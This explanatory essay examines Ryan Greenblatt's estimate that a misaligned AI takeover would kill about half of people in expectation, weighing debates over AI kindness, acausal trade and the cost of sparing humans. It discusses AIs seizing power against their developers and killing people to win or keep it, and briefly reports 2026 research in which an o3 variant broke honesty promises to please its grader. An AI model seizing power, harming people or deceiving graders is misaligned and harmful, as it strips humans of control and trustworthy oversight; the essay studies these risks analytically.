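# Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would die in an AI takeover

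## What Greenblatt asked and what he answered

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, seize power over the world from humans. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt asked what fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs (roughly, AIs whose aims their developers did not intend) took over. He guessed that, in that case, around 50% of the people now alive would die in expectation, and that literal human extinction was around 25% likely.

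Both figures assume that an AI takeover has happened. To get an overall risk, a reader has to multiply them by a probability of takeover, which the post does not give. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's numbers and thinks a takeover is 20% likely would put the chance of extinction by this route at 5% and the expected share of people killed at 10%. The closing lines of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* at first gave the totals without mentioning that they assume a takeover, and one LessWrong reader had to go back through the text to check. Greenblatt then added "conditional on AI takeover" to the end of the LessWrong copy.

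"In expectation" means that the 50% is an average over many possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It includes a 25% chance that everybody dies. In the other outcomes, the share of people killed could be anything from almost nobody to most of humanity.

Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to subvert their developers. He now appears on the technical staff list of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents. He described the post as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and said he had run out of time to discuss in detail why an AI might want to keep people alive.

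According to a footnote, Greenblatt originally wrote it to explain why he expected more deaths and a higher chance of extinction than someone else did. By the time it appeared, it was also relevant to a dispute with people who expected far more deaths than he did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will pursue goals that nobody chose and everyone on Earth will die. They conclude that governments must stop attempts to build one, and MIRI (2024) had already made a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development the objective of its communications. Greenblatt called it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die in a takeover, and found the replies he had heard to the counterarguments "not very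 compelling".

He does share a good deal with the book's authors. If the AIs held effectively all power and had no reason of any kind to keep humans alive, he thinks all humans would die. He sees three ways for that, or something short of it, to come about:

- AIs might kill large numbers of people because it helps them win power or hold on to it, and failed attempts along the way might kill many more.
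- AI-run industry might grow so fast that it makes Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, while the AIs care too little about people to pay the (in his view tiny) cost of sparing them.
- AIs might actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

### What counts as takeover, death and extinction

The figures depend on unusually specific definitions. Greenblatt counts an AI as misaligned if it ends up "egregiously going against the intentions" of its developer and no other human group controls it. A takeover happens when such AIs seize effectively all the power held by civilisations that began on Earth. The estimate therefore excludes a dictator who conquers the world with obedient AIs. It also excludes AIs that acquire their power by paying humans or trading with them, provided they largely keep their side of the deals. Greenblatt also leaves out futures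 in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of power. The last two exclusions remove some of the gentler ways humans might give up control, so his numbers don't cover every future in which AIs end up in charge.

Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual. His definition includes changing a person without their informed consent, if they would consider the change about as bad as dying or worse, or if it effectively turns them into someone else. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they highly approve of it. Uploading a person, which means scanning their brain and running it as a computer program, does not count as death if they consented to it or would be fine with it on reflection. Otherwise it does, including when they object because they strongly dislike what happens to them after the scan.

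So uploading would count as death for a religious believer who would never accept being copied into a machine, but not for a neighbour who comes to accept the idea. This may matter more than people in the field expect, since one commenter was willing to bet that a significant part of the population finds uploading more frightening than death. Another pointed out that an AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a modest standard of living, and life as an upload at a standard a thousand times higher. Most would choose to be uploaded, and the commenter thought this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". Greenblatt agreed that such cases were messy, but he did not think that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would change his numbers much, since keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources. He also accepted that an upload the AI stores and never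 runs is dead.

Extinction means that the takeover causes every human in this universe to die, in this broad sense, within 300 years. This includes a gradual dying-out as well as a massacre. An extinction still counts if the AI later simulates humans who have no real connection with anyone now living. The definition excludes cases where humans make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have carried on, or to become something very inhuman.

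Greenblatt mentions that living people might suffer fates as bad as death or worse, but he doesn't put a number on these. He also sets aside the possibility that our world is a simulation, which he calls "a huge complication". If it is, his estimate describes what would happen inside the simulation if whoever runs it continued it faithfully.

### How his guesses have moved

Greenblatt had already put numbers on the question in 2023, during a long dispute in the comments on Soares's LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* The post argued that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would destroy them. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. Greenblatt guessed that, given a takeover, there was a 50% chance the AI would kill more than 99% of people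 and, if it did, a two-thirds chance it would kill everyone, which puts the chance of extinction at about one in three. When someone asked why his first figure was as high as 50% given how many of his points went the other way, he replied with a "Shrug" and said he was feeling more like a third that day.

He later edited the comment, changing his estimates to perhaps 40% that the AI would kill more than half of people and 20% that it would kill more than 99%.

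The 2025 post is slightly more pessimistic about extinction than these 2023 estimates. If more than 99% of people die in only 20% of takeovers, extinction can be at most 20% likely, and the post puts it at 25%. The comparison is loose because in 2023 he had not yet written out his definition of death, and he did not count it as killing if the AI froze people's brains and revived them later. The discussion under the post led him to raise his estimates further. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at maybe 35%, compared with about 25% in the post for "a high fraction" of people. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at maybe 25%, apparently from industrial expansion alone, compared with 15% in the post. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction, which is slightly at odds with his view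 that the treatment of uploads hardly matters.

These are one researcher's judgements, so a ten-point change from one sitting to the next is unsurprising. LessWrong's editors nonetheless curated the post, which means they chose to promote it to the site's readers. The curator disagreed with the post's conclusion but thought it good to promote something that reached a different conclusion from the book's. Greenblatt found it "somewhat sad/depressing/unfortunate" that the editors had chosen low-effort notes, though he conceded that there wasn't a better post to curate at the time. One reader said they never knew how seriously to take the percentages in posts of this kind, and doubted that anyone knew enough to give a number.

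### Whether the number matters

Greenblatt wrote that, on typical worldviews, it probably shouldn't change your actions much whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether you put the chance of extinction at 10% or 90%. In either case, humans lose control of their future, which is likely to be much worse as a result. He made the same point in 2023, when he called it "totally insane" to rely on the AI's mercy and hoped that nobody's concern about AI depended on whether it would kill literally everyone. In the same thread, Christiano said the probability of billions dying was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%.

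One commenter there disagreed, writing that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who ends up controlling distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been going on podcasts to say that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill us all. If that is false, the commenter argued, he was frightening people about what they care about most to advance a goal they may care little about. Climate activists, likewise, should not claim that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans.

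Suppose someone gives no weight to the far future and thinks a takeover is 20% likely. If takeovers kill 25% of people on average, that person has a 5% chance of dying in one; if they kill 90%, the chance is 18%. Someone who expects no great benefit from advanced AI will find both risks intolerable, and for them Greenblatt is right. But someone who is seriously ill and hopes AI will find a cure might accept a 5% risk and not an 18% one. Greenblatt has acknowledged elsewhere that the death toll could be a crux for some people, though it isn't one for Soares and Yudkowsky, who care mainly about the very long run.

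Soares seems to regard even the lower estimates as decisive. A comment under *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending the book's title, reproduces one of his tweets. In it, he finds it weird for people to give the technology they are building a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if somebody stopped them all. The 25% in the tweet is an overall risk, whereas Greenblatt's 25% applies only after a takeover, which leaves the person in the example with an overall estimate of 5%.

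In the 2023 thread, Soares denied misleading anyone. He said his post explained only why an indifferent AI would kill us, and he added a note at the top to make that clear. He admitted that he had given little thought to what happens to humans after a takeover, because he is mostly focused on "making the future of the physical universe wonderful". But he could see no plausible way for humanity to continue that did not involve something he would squarely call death. He agreed there might be exotic afterlives, such as aliens restoring people from stored records of their brains, but did not think he had to mention them each time. He argued that most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they warn their friends of lethal dangers without adding a caveat about heaven. He accepted that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would live on, confined to the solar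 system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome improbable.

The defence works for stored brains, which most people would call dead. It is weaker for the case Greenblatt has in mind, where the AI keeps people physically alive because doing so takes few resources. In that case, the argument has to be about how likely the AI is to do this.

Greenblatt has made a related complaint about "notkilleveryoneism", a name some people in the field use for the work of stopping AI from killing everyone. He thinks the word is misleading if the people who use it don't see the death of literally everyone as the central outcome of a takeover. He compared this to someone claiming to work on preventing Vladimir Putin from killing everybody in the United States, then admitting when asked that they don't expect him to and mostly want to keep him from gaining more power. Greenblatt suspected that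 "kill literally everyone" had caught on partly because it is a convenient phrase. He didn't object to people saying it after seriously considering the counterarguments, and he thought that anyone who puts the chance of a misaligned takeover killing everyone above 75% could honestly say flatly that it will. A defender of MIRI's language set a stricter bar. They would not talk that way if they gave humanity even a 10% chance of keeping some small future of its own, but they thought the chance was far lower than that.

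## Deaths from industrial expansion and the cost of preventing them

The largest cause of death in Greenblatt's estimate is a side effect of what he calls the industrial expansion. More energy and materials would help an AI with almost any goal, so an AI that held all the power on Earth would probably build factories that build more factories, first on Earth and then in space.

Heat from industry could by itself make Earth uninhabitable. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts and the sunlight Earth intercepts at about 200,000 trillion. After fourteen doublings, power use would match that sunlight. Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, so Earth would then have to shed at least twice as much heat as it does today, and its surface would be roughly 50°C hotter, or more. Another doubling or two would boil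 the oceans. If AI-run industry stayed on Earth and doubled every year, this would take about fifteen years. Greenblatt also mentions that AIs might take apart the biosphere for energy and material, or dismantle the planet.

Soares gave other reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI could burn living things for energy, which would let it think or build slightly faster. He quoted from memory a figure that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would also leave Earth to freeze. Soares argued that the far greater supply of energy elsewhere would not protect the biosphere, because an AI could take both, and an indifferent one would do so as long as the biosphere held more energy than it took to collect. He added that people who had just built one superintelligence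 might build another, and that killing them would be easier than policing them.

Some of these points are much stronger than others. Christiano thought the energy in the biosphere was negligible, and that rapid industry wrecking the climate was a more important and more plausible concern than a blocked Sun. Another commenter said that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what people need to live. But any one of the points would be enough for an indifferent AI to kill everyone, and Greenblatt agrees that such an AI would do so.

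An indifferent AI would not spare people merely because it would give up little by doing so. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, was responding to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't give you $77 just because he would never miss it. Readers objected that Arnault does give to charity, around $100 million by one count. But he gives to causes he wants to support, so the objection hardly affects Yudkowsky's narrow point that a sum being small to Arnault is not enough to make him give it away. Whether an AI would spare people therefore depends on whether it would want to at all, and on how much it would have to give up to do so.

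### What it would cost to spare people

In 2023, Christiano guessed that an AI could get something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans than by sparing them. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including protecting people they mostly don't care about. A billionth of humanity's resources, the top of his range, is about $100,000 a year.

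Food, air and power for the survivors make up almost none of the cost of preventing these deaths. Yudkowsky estimates that 800 billion watts would power every human body, about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Greenblatt says that even giving humans their own star after a few decades would take far less than one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the resources in all the galaxies.

For the AIs, the main drawback of saving people is delay. If they pause for a month to get people to safety, everything they do afterwards happens a month later, including the launch of their first ships to other galaxies. During that month, the expansion of the universe moves some of the most distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

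Ord calculated how fast this happens. The region we could affect, even at the speed of light, has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and contains some 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

$$\frac{3 \times 1}{16.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx \frac{1}{5.5 \times 10^{9}}$$

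Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. A month's delay therefore means losing about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. The proportions are much the same for ships travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light, though they depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He says this would probably lose "well less than one billionth" of cosmic resources, meaning everything in space that the AIs could eventually reach. Ord's figures support this estimate, since they imply that a month's delay would lose about a sixtieth of a billionth of those resources and a year's delay about a fifth of a billionth.

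A month sounds optimistic, since the AIs would have to move about 3,000 people a second to get eight billion people into shelters in that time. But the argument still holds if the job takes longer, because even a ten-year delay would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by only about two billionths. Ord thought a year's wait would be worthwhile if it raised a civilisation's chance of success by just one part in 5 billion, and a patient AI might have many reasons to wait that long anyway.

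Greenblatt considers three ways AIs could spare people and ranks them by the share of cosmic resources they would use. Keeping people only as uploads would use the least, which might be a trillionth or even less. Keeping people physically alive in shelters would use more, though the AIs could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere. Leaving Earth intact would use the most, but he thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth.

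Greenblatt's figure for uploads is hard to reconcile with his later comment that the delays for uploading people and for sheltering them seemed comparable. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days, which is very little time to round up and scan everyone on Earth. If the delays are comparable, both options should lose the AI about the same amount of resources. This helps his case, since an AI would save little by uploading people instead of keeping their bodies alive.

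One commenter suspected that leaving Earth intact would delay an AI much longer than this. The AI could expand at full speed from the start using material from Earth, or it could leave Earth mostly alone and begin with the Moon and then Mercury, where some delays would be harder to avoid. Greenblatt replied that the AI could expand on Earth at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move people into them, pausing where necessary so that environmental damage didn't kill anyone in the meantime, and finish the expansion afterwards. He estimated that an AI that left Earth intact and grew mostly in space would be delayed by less than three years, and probably less than one. A three-year delay would lose it about nine galaxies, or a little over half a billionth of the total. The commenter agreed that this was a small share but still thought it was a lot of galaxies.

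The plan works only if the AI decides to save people while there is still time to build the shelters. One reader thought that an AI that cared about other animals as much as humans would need far more resources, because it would also have to protect those animals and the ecosystems they depend on. Greenblatt agreed, but he expected an AI to give more weight to what humans want. Leaving Earth intact would save most of the animals anyway, and he estimates that this would still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

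### Why a small motivation might not be enough

An AI has a small motivation to keep humans alive if it would spend between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources on their survival. Greenblatt thinks this would usually be enough to stop the AI's industrial expansion from killing most people, but he describes three ways it could fail.

The AI might be impatient. He has in mind an AI for which a month's delay costs much more than one part in a million, and it takes surprisingly little impatience to get there. Suppose the AI discounts the future at 1% a year, meaning that it values something it will get in a year about 1% less than the same thing now. If everything arrives a month late, the AI loses

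$$1 - 1.01^{-1/12} \approx 0.0008$$

of the total value, or about 800 parts per million. That is nearly a million times a billionth, so a small motivation would be nowhere near enough. Even an AI with a discount rate of about a thousandth of 1% a year would lose one part in a million.

Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans. His estimate covers only takeovers that happen, so few of them should involve very impatient AIs. This is convincing for an AI that values an outcome half as much for each year it is delayed. But if the discount is 1% a year, the AI would lose only about a tenth of the value even in a takeover that lasted a decade, and it would want power almost as much as a perfectly patient AI would. This seems to me the weakest of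 his replies, because it rules out only very impatient AIs, and the problem comes from mildly impatient ones.

 

At a 1% annual discount rate, a month's delay would lose the AI slightly less than a thousandth of its resources, the level at which Greenblatt starts to call a motivation large. An AI with a large motivation to keep humans alive might therefore accept that loss to provide shelters, but leaving Earth intact could mean a year's delay and a loss of a full 1%.

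Delay could also put an AI at a disadvantage if several AIs are competing to expand and can't coordinate, because one that stops to save people falls behind. Christiano explained that going a few days faster barely changes how much the AIs get in total in the long run, but it can give one of them a much larger share. Suppose two equally matched AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. It ends up with half as much industry as its rival, which is a third of their combined total instead of half. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

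The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, so that each would again give up only a tiny fraction of its resources. Commenters disagreed about how easy that would be. One expected the AIs to divide the universe between themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations, while another saw no reason why AIs would coordinate more easily than humans. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, this danger is smaller than Christiano feared.

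Finally, the AI might care a little about keeping people alive but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Humanity might gladly spend Christiano's $100 a year on any number of good causes, for example, but somebody has to take on the job. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion may be better at this than humans are, and he calls this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

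John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026, is less confident that the AIs would behave rationally. He argues that when today's AIs defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona, and that some future AIs may do the same instead of calculating how many galaxies they would lose. Greenblatt would presumably answer that developers select AIs strongly for capability, which he thinks rules out most obvious kinds of irrationality. Such selection makes an AI that can't run an industrial expansion unlikely, but it does less to rule out one that runs the expansion well and behaves strangely towards humans.

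### From 85% to the death toll

Greenblatt guesses there is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motivation isn't enough. The chance that they have the motivation and it is enough is therefore 85% times 80%, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

He then allows for a 30% chance that the AIs have a large motivation to spare people, which would probably overcome impatience and the other obstacles. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to perhaps 15%, and raises the chance that the AIs spare people to 72%. He adds a little more because some AIs may not want a fast expansion at all, but not much, since if there are several AIs, only some of them need to start one, and whatever else the AIs do might also kill people.

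That leaves about a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it causes extinction. (He later raised both figures.) His expected death toll from this cause is about 30% of people:

| Outcome of the expansion | Chance | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 15% | 15 points |
| A large share of people die, but not everyone | 10% | about 7 points |
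| A smaller share die, or nobody | 75% | about 7 points |

The middle row implies that about 70% of people die on average in those cases. The bottom row implies an average of about 9%, so Greenblatt expects many deaths even when the AIs mostly spare people.

Greenblatt doesn't explain how he got the 15% for extinction, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motivation to spare anyone. If the estimate comes from that chance, everyone dies if the AIs don't care at all, and some people survive if the AIs care a little but not enough. This is plausible, because an AI in a hurry could shelter a few thousand people with almost no delay. But if so few survived, the middle row should contribute nearly 10 points instead of 7.

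Levin doubts that many people would die in this way. He thinks that humans who saw the oceans were about to boil would fight back desperately and either defeat the AI or provoke it into exterminating them. For billions to die passively, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to spare them while it took power, but not enough to spare them afterwards. Greenblatt's figures, however, start from a point where the AIs already hold effectively all the power, so any resistance has failed or never began. Levin's argument is therefore a reason to expect more of the killing to happen during the takeover and less afterwards.

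The result depends heavily on the 85% chance of a small motivation. If that chance were 50%, and everything else stayed the same, the AIs would spare people in about 43% of takeovers instead of 72%.

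## Why an AI that took over might keep humans alive

Greenblatt considers it 85% likely that the AI would have a small motivation to spare people, and the Redwood Research post gives two possible sources for it. The AI might care about people itself, or somebody else might offer it something in exchange for keeping people alive. When a reader asked how much each contributed, Greenblatt replied, "Maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic? Idk though."

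### An AI that cares slightly

Much of the case that an AI might care about humans comes from an argument Christiano had with Soares on LessWrong in 2023. Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving some weight to what existing weaker agents want. Someone who only liked how cows look might replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects, but a kind person would care a little whether the actual cows get what they want. He measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want, and he thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth on whatever weak agents happen to exist.

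Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, spend at least a million times more than that, and he wanted to know what made them so unusual. People's preferences differ from person to person and conflict within each person. If an AI's preferences are just as messy, there are many ways for a trillionth of them to be kind. He also didn't expect training to remove such a small amount of kindness, because an AI that gives up a trillionth of its resources performs almost as well as one that gives up nothing.

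Christiano argued that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether it will kill them, so it would make sense to ask whether AIs will be kind even if people weren't kind themselves. He accepted that the question of whether AIs will like art would be open to the objection that people ask it only because they like art themselves.

As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky traced human kindness to about ten accidents of human history. For example, people needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of them, and they used their own feelings to model other people's. Yudkowsky concluded that machine learning was very unlikely to produce the same result. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that if ten separate things each push a mind towards kindness, some things will probably push other minds that way too. AIs learn by imitating humans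 who are known to be kind, and their developers then reward them for seeming kind. He thought that putting the chance of a slightly kind AI near zero "seems like a joke", though he could see it being 50% or somewhat lower.

Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's points compelling, which was that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He conceded that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it were trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a significant liability.

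Research from 2026 indirectly supports Christiano's worry that training can change a model's motives, but none of it measures kindness, so it doesn't show that training removes kindness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and taught them different beliefs about what the automated grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise to be honest 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, couldn't reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate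 which training pressures make a trait more common.

Kindness could also disappear later. Another LessWrong commenter expected AIs to build more AIs and compete for resources, and thought tiny amounts of caring were especially likely to erode before the AIs learned to coordinate.

### Caring in the wrong way

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares granted that horses are still around because some people enjoy having them. He wrote that an AI would likewise spare humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy anything it could build out of their bodies. He also accepted that an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on existing weak agents "in precisely the right way" would have a decent chance of giving people an enjoyable future. But he objected that there are a great many other ways to care about weak agents.

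An AI might grant people's wishes, for instance, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It is also unclear whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend the $5 satisfying them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship.

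*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, just as humans who want to preserve nature would probably still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. The page suggests that the AI might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

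These examples are better evidence that the future would be bad than that people would die. Life under the permanent rule of 2020s values might be stifling, but people would be alive. The nematode paradise might have no room for humans, and humans who were drastically edited without their consent could count as dead under Greenblatt's definition. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument would raise his estimated death toll only if most of the ways an AI could care slightly led to outcomes like the nematode paradise or the drastic edits.

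Christiano thought this unlikely, because people who want to help someone usually ask first. If the creatures strongly dislike the proposed help, a normal person tries something else. That person can see that the creatures don't want to die without a complete theory of what they would want on reflection. Another participant pointed out that a helper who is afraid of getting it wrong can always leave the creatures alone. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But he shifted his view slightly, and now gave at least a one in 1,000 chance that a typical misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred.

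Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that an AI's kindness would survive its own thinking. He compared it to concern for the gods. Someone from a pre-modern society might find it odd that people today do nothing for the gods, but people today don't feel they have given up any of their values. They stopped finding "gods" a useful way to describe the world. He expected an AI to drop the concept of "existing weak agents" in the same way, and perhaps to favor beings it could create instead. One reply was that an AI with any kindness at all would steer its thinking away from an outcome it found horrifying. Habryka answered that the process would feel horrifying to him but not to the AI.

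### Payment from others

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them if somebody made it worth its while.

The simplest case is ordinary trade. In a billion years, an AI's ships might meet an alien civilisation willing to give up a few star systems in exchange for a population of living humans. This would only work if there were aliens within reach who wanted humans in particular, and if the AI thought of the possibility before the humans were dead.

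Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other will do. Suppose humans on another branch of the quantum multiverse keep control of their AIs and decide to use a small part of their universe for whatever our AI values, but only if they predict that it would spare the humans in its power. Our AI predicts their decision and spares us. For this to work, the AI must care about things it can never observe, and both sides must be good enough at predicting each other. Enough civilisations must also keep control of their AIs and want to use some of their resources to rescue strangers. Greenblatt admits that nearly all of these civilisations might have better uses for their resources, but he thinks a tiny fraction could be enough.

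The third possibility doesn't require the AI to know about acausal trade. Christiano suggested that humans who had kept control could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really has taken over can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose it puts the chance at one in a thousand, and expects the reward for sparing humans to be worth a millionth as much to it as the whole reachable universe. Sparing them then has an expected value of a billionth of that universe, about sixty times what the AI would lose from a month's delay. But this only works if the AI takes the possibility seriously and wants something the simulators can give. Greenblatt says it's unclear how this would work out.

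Habryka found trade a more convincing reason than kindness for an AI to keep humans alive, though he noted that the argument is somewhat circular. Humans can offer a share of the universe only if they had some chance of ending up in control of it, so the worse their odds of building a safe AI, the less they have to offer. Aliens who did better at making their AIs safe could still make the trade on humans' behalf, and Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some such aliens exist, even if making AIs safe is very hard.

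A further problem with all three kinds of trade is that different parties may want different things from the AIs. A commenter on the Redwood Research post compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God just in case. That argument is weaker if there are several possible gods with different demands. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if whoever offered the most wanted something almost as bad for humans as death. He also thought the AIs might have time to work out such trades before they killed anyone, and that they probably could have done so in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AIs take over.

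### Peaches, apples and galaxies

One reader argued that "slight caring" doesn't imply "a slight percentage of resources". If you value peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. In the same way, an AI that likes humans slightly may always find something it likes better. Even a billionth of the reachable universe contains whole galaxies, each with something like a hundred billion stars.

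Greenblatt answered that he didn't mean a slight preference of that sort. He meant that the AI really would give up its tiny fraction of resources, however rich it turned out to be. The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let $N$ be the number of galaxies the AI could reach and $\delta$ the share of them it would lose by stopping to save people. If human survival is worth a fixed number of galaxies $V$ to the AI, it saves people only when

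$$V > \delta N,$$

which is harder to satisfy the bigger the universe is. If the AI will spend a fraction $f$ of whatever it has, the condition is

$$fN > \delta N, \quad \text{or simply} \quad f > \delta,$$

and the size of the universe no longer matters.

An AI that put a fixed value on each human life would have to value each person at more than three stars before it would delay its expansion by a month to avoid killing everyone. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose it about 25 billion stars, and there are about eight billion people. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog imagined an AI that values people far less, losing 1 point for every human it kills and gaining 1,000 points for every star it can use. The commenter concluded that this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing eight billion people. But it would value all those people at only eight million stars, which it would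 lose in about a quarter of an hour of delay.

Greenblatt argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter was arranged would have no reason to favour humans, who "just happened to be using the matter". One reader thought that the idea of dividing one's concern among several things described people and committees well but fit AIs trained by reinforcement learning poorly. Another called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring how large the numbers are, because that habit would make it much worse at everything else.

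The second reader goes too far. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity can still reason about quantities, and an AI could likewise reason well about galaxies while setting aside a fixed share of them, or while refusing to kill people no matter what it would gain. So Greenblatt's kind of caring is possible, but not necessarily likely, and he offered little beyond the human example to show that it is.

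The human example is open to dispute. Greenblatt expected that humans who met aliens wouldn't kill them to turn their planet into computers. A commenter imagined in reply a species whose conventional moral view is that everyone, including children, should be turned into paperclips. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention, and doubted that people respect the wishes of weaker beings in a way that is safe for those beings.

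Another worry was that an AI might care slightly about humans but also care slightly about an enormous number of other things. This is less serious than it sounds, because an AI can give a billionth of its resources to each of a billion causes before it runs out. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book imagines an AI with "millions or billions of preferences", so resources might run short, but only at the very top of that range.

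### Living people or stored copies

Soares answered Greenblatt's post on Twitter in 2025. He was glad they agreed on what he saw as the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. He took the rest of the post to say that the AI might care a little about humans, or might make backups of them and sell them to aliens. On the possibility that it might care a little, he replied that any weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that the people now alive probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. He added that if they were, the result would probably be unpleasant.

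Soares thought selling backups was a narrow outcome, and he was sceptical of the high probability, perhaps above 50%, that Greenblatt appeared to give it. He also expected most versions of it to involve a step that most people would call death. It is unclear whether "death" is the right word if the AI sells several copies of a person, if the person doesn't start running until they reach an alien zoo billions of years from now, or if the aliens distort the person's mind before restoring them. As in 2023, Soares thought such cases too exotic to need a caveat each time he explained the basic danger.

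The commenter who had brought up Pascal's wager made a stronger case for storage. Some buyers might want a pristine copy of humanity rather than one that had developed on its own for millions of years in poor conditions. Others might only be curious about humans. A stored copy would suit the widest range of buyers, since the AI could rebuild the solar system later for anyone who wanted it. An AI that kept only living people could sell only to what the commenter called "Very Specific Altruists".

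Greenblatt thought that much of the demand would come from beings who wanted humans to get what humans want, and most people want to stay physically alive. He also thought that keeping them physically alive would take the AI few more resources than scanning them. The commenter wasn't persuaded that such beings would see humans as people whose wishes count, and suggested that powerful minds might respect our agency about as much as we respect a tree's and give us a pleasant zoo designed partly for some other purpose.

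The point about a wider range of customers may be weaker than it seems. If the AI can scan a brain without destroying it, it can store a copy for curious customers and still keep the original person alive for altruistic ones. Storing copies would lead to deaths only if scanning destroys the brain, or if the AI isn't willing to spend the small amount of extra resources needed to shelter people.

### How likely is either motive?

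In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that the AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. At Ord's rate, that share would cover a delay of about six months. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to spend that much, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody else is offering more for some other outcome.

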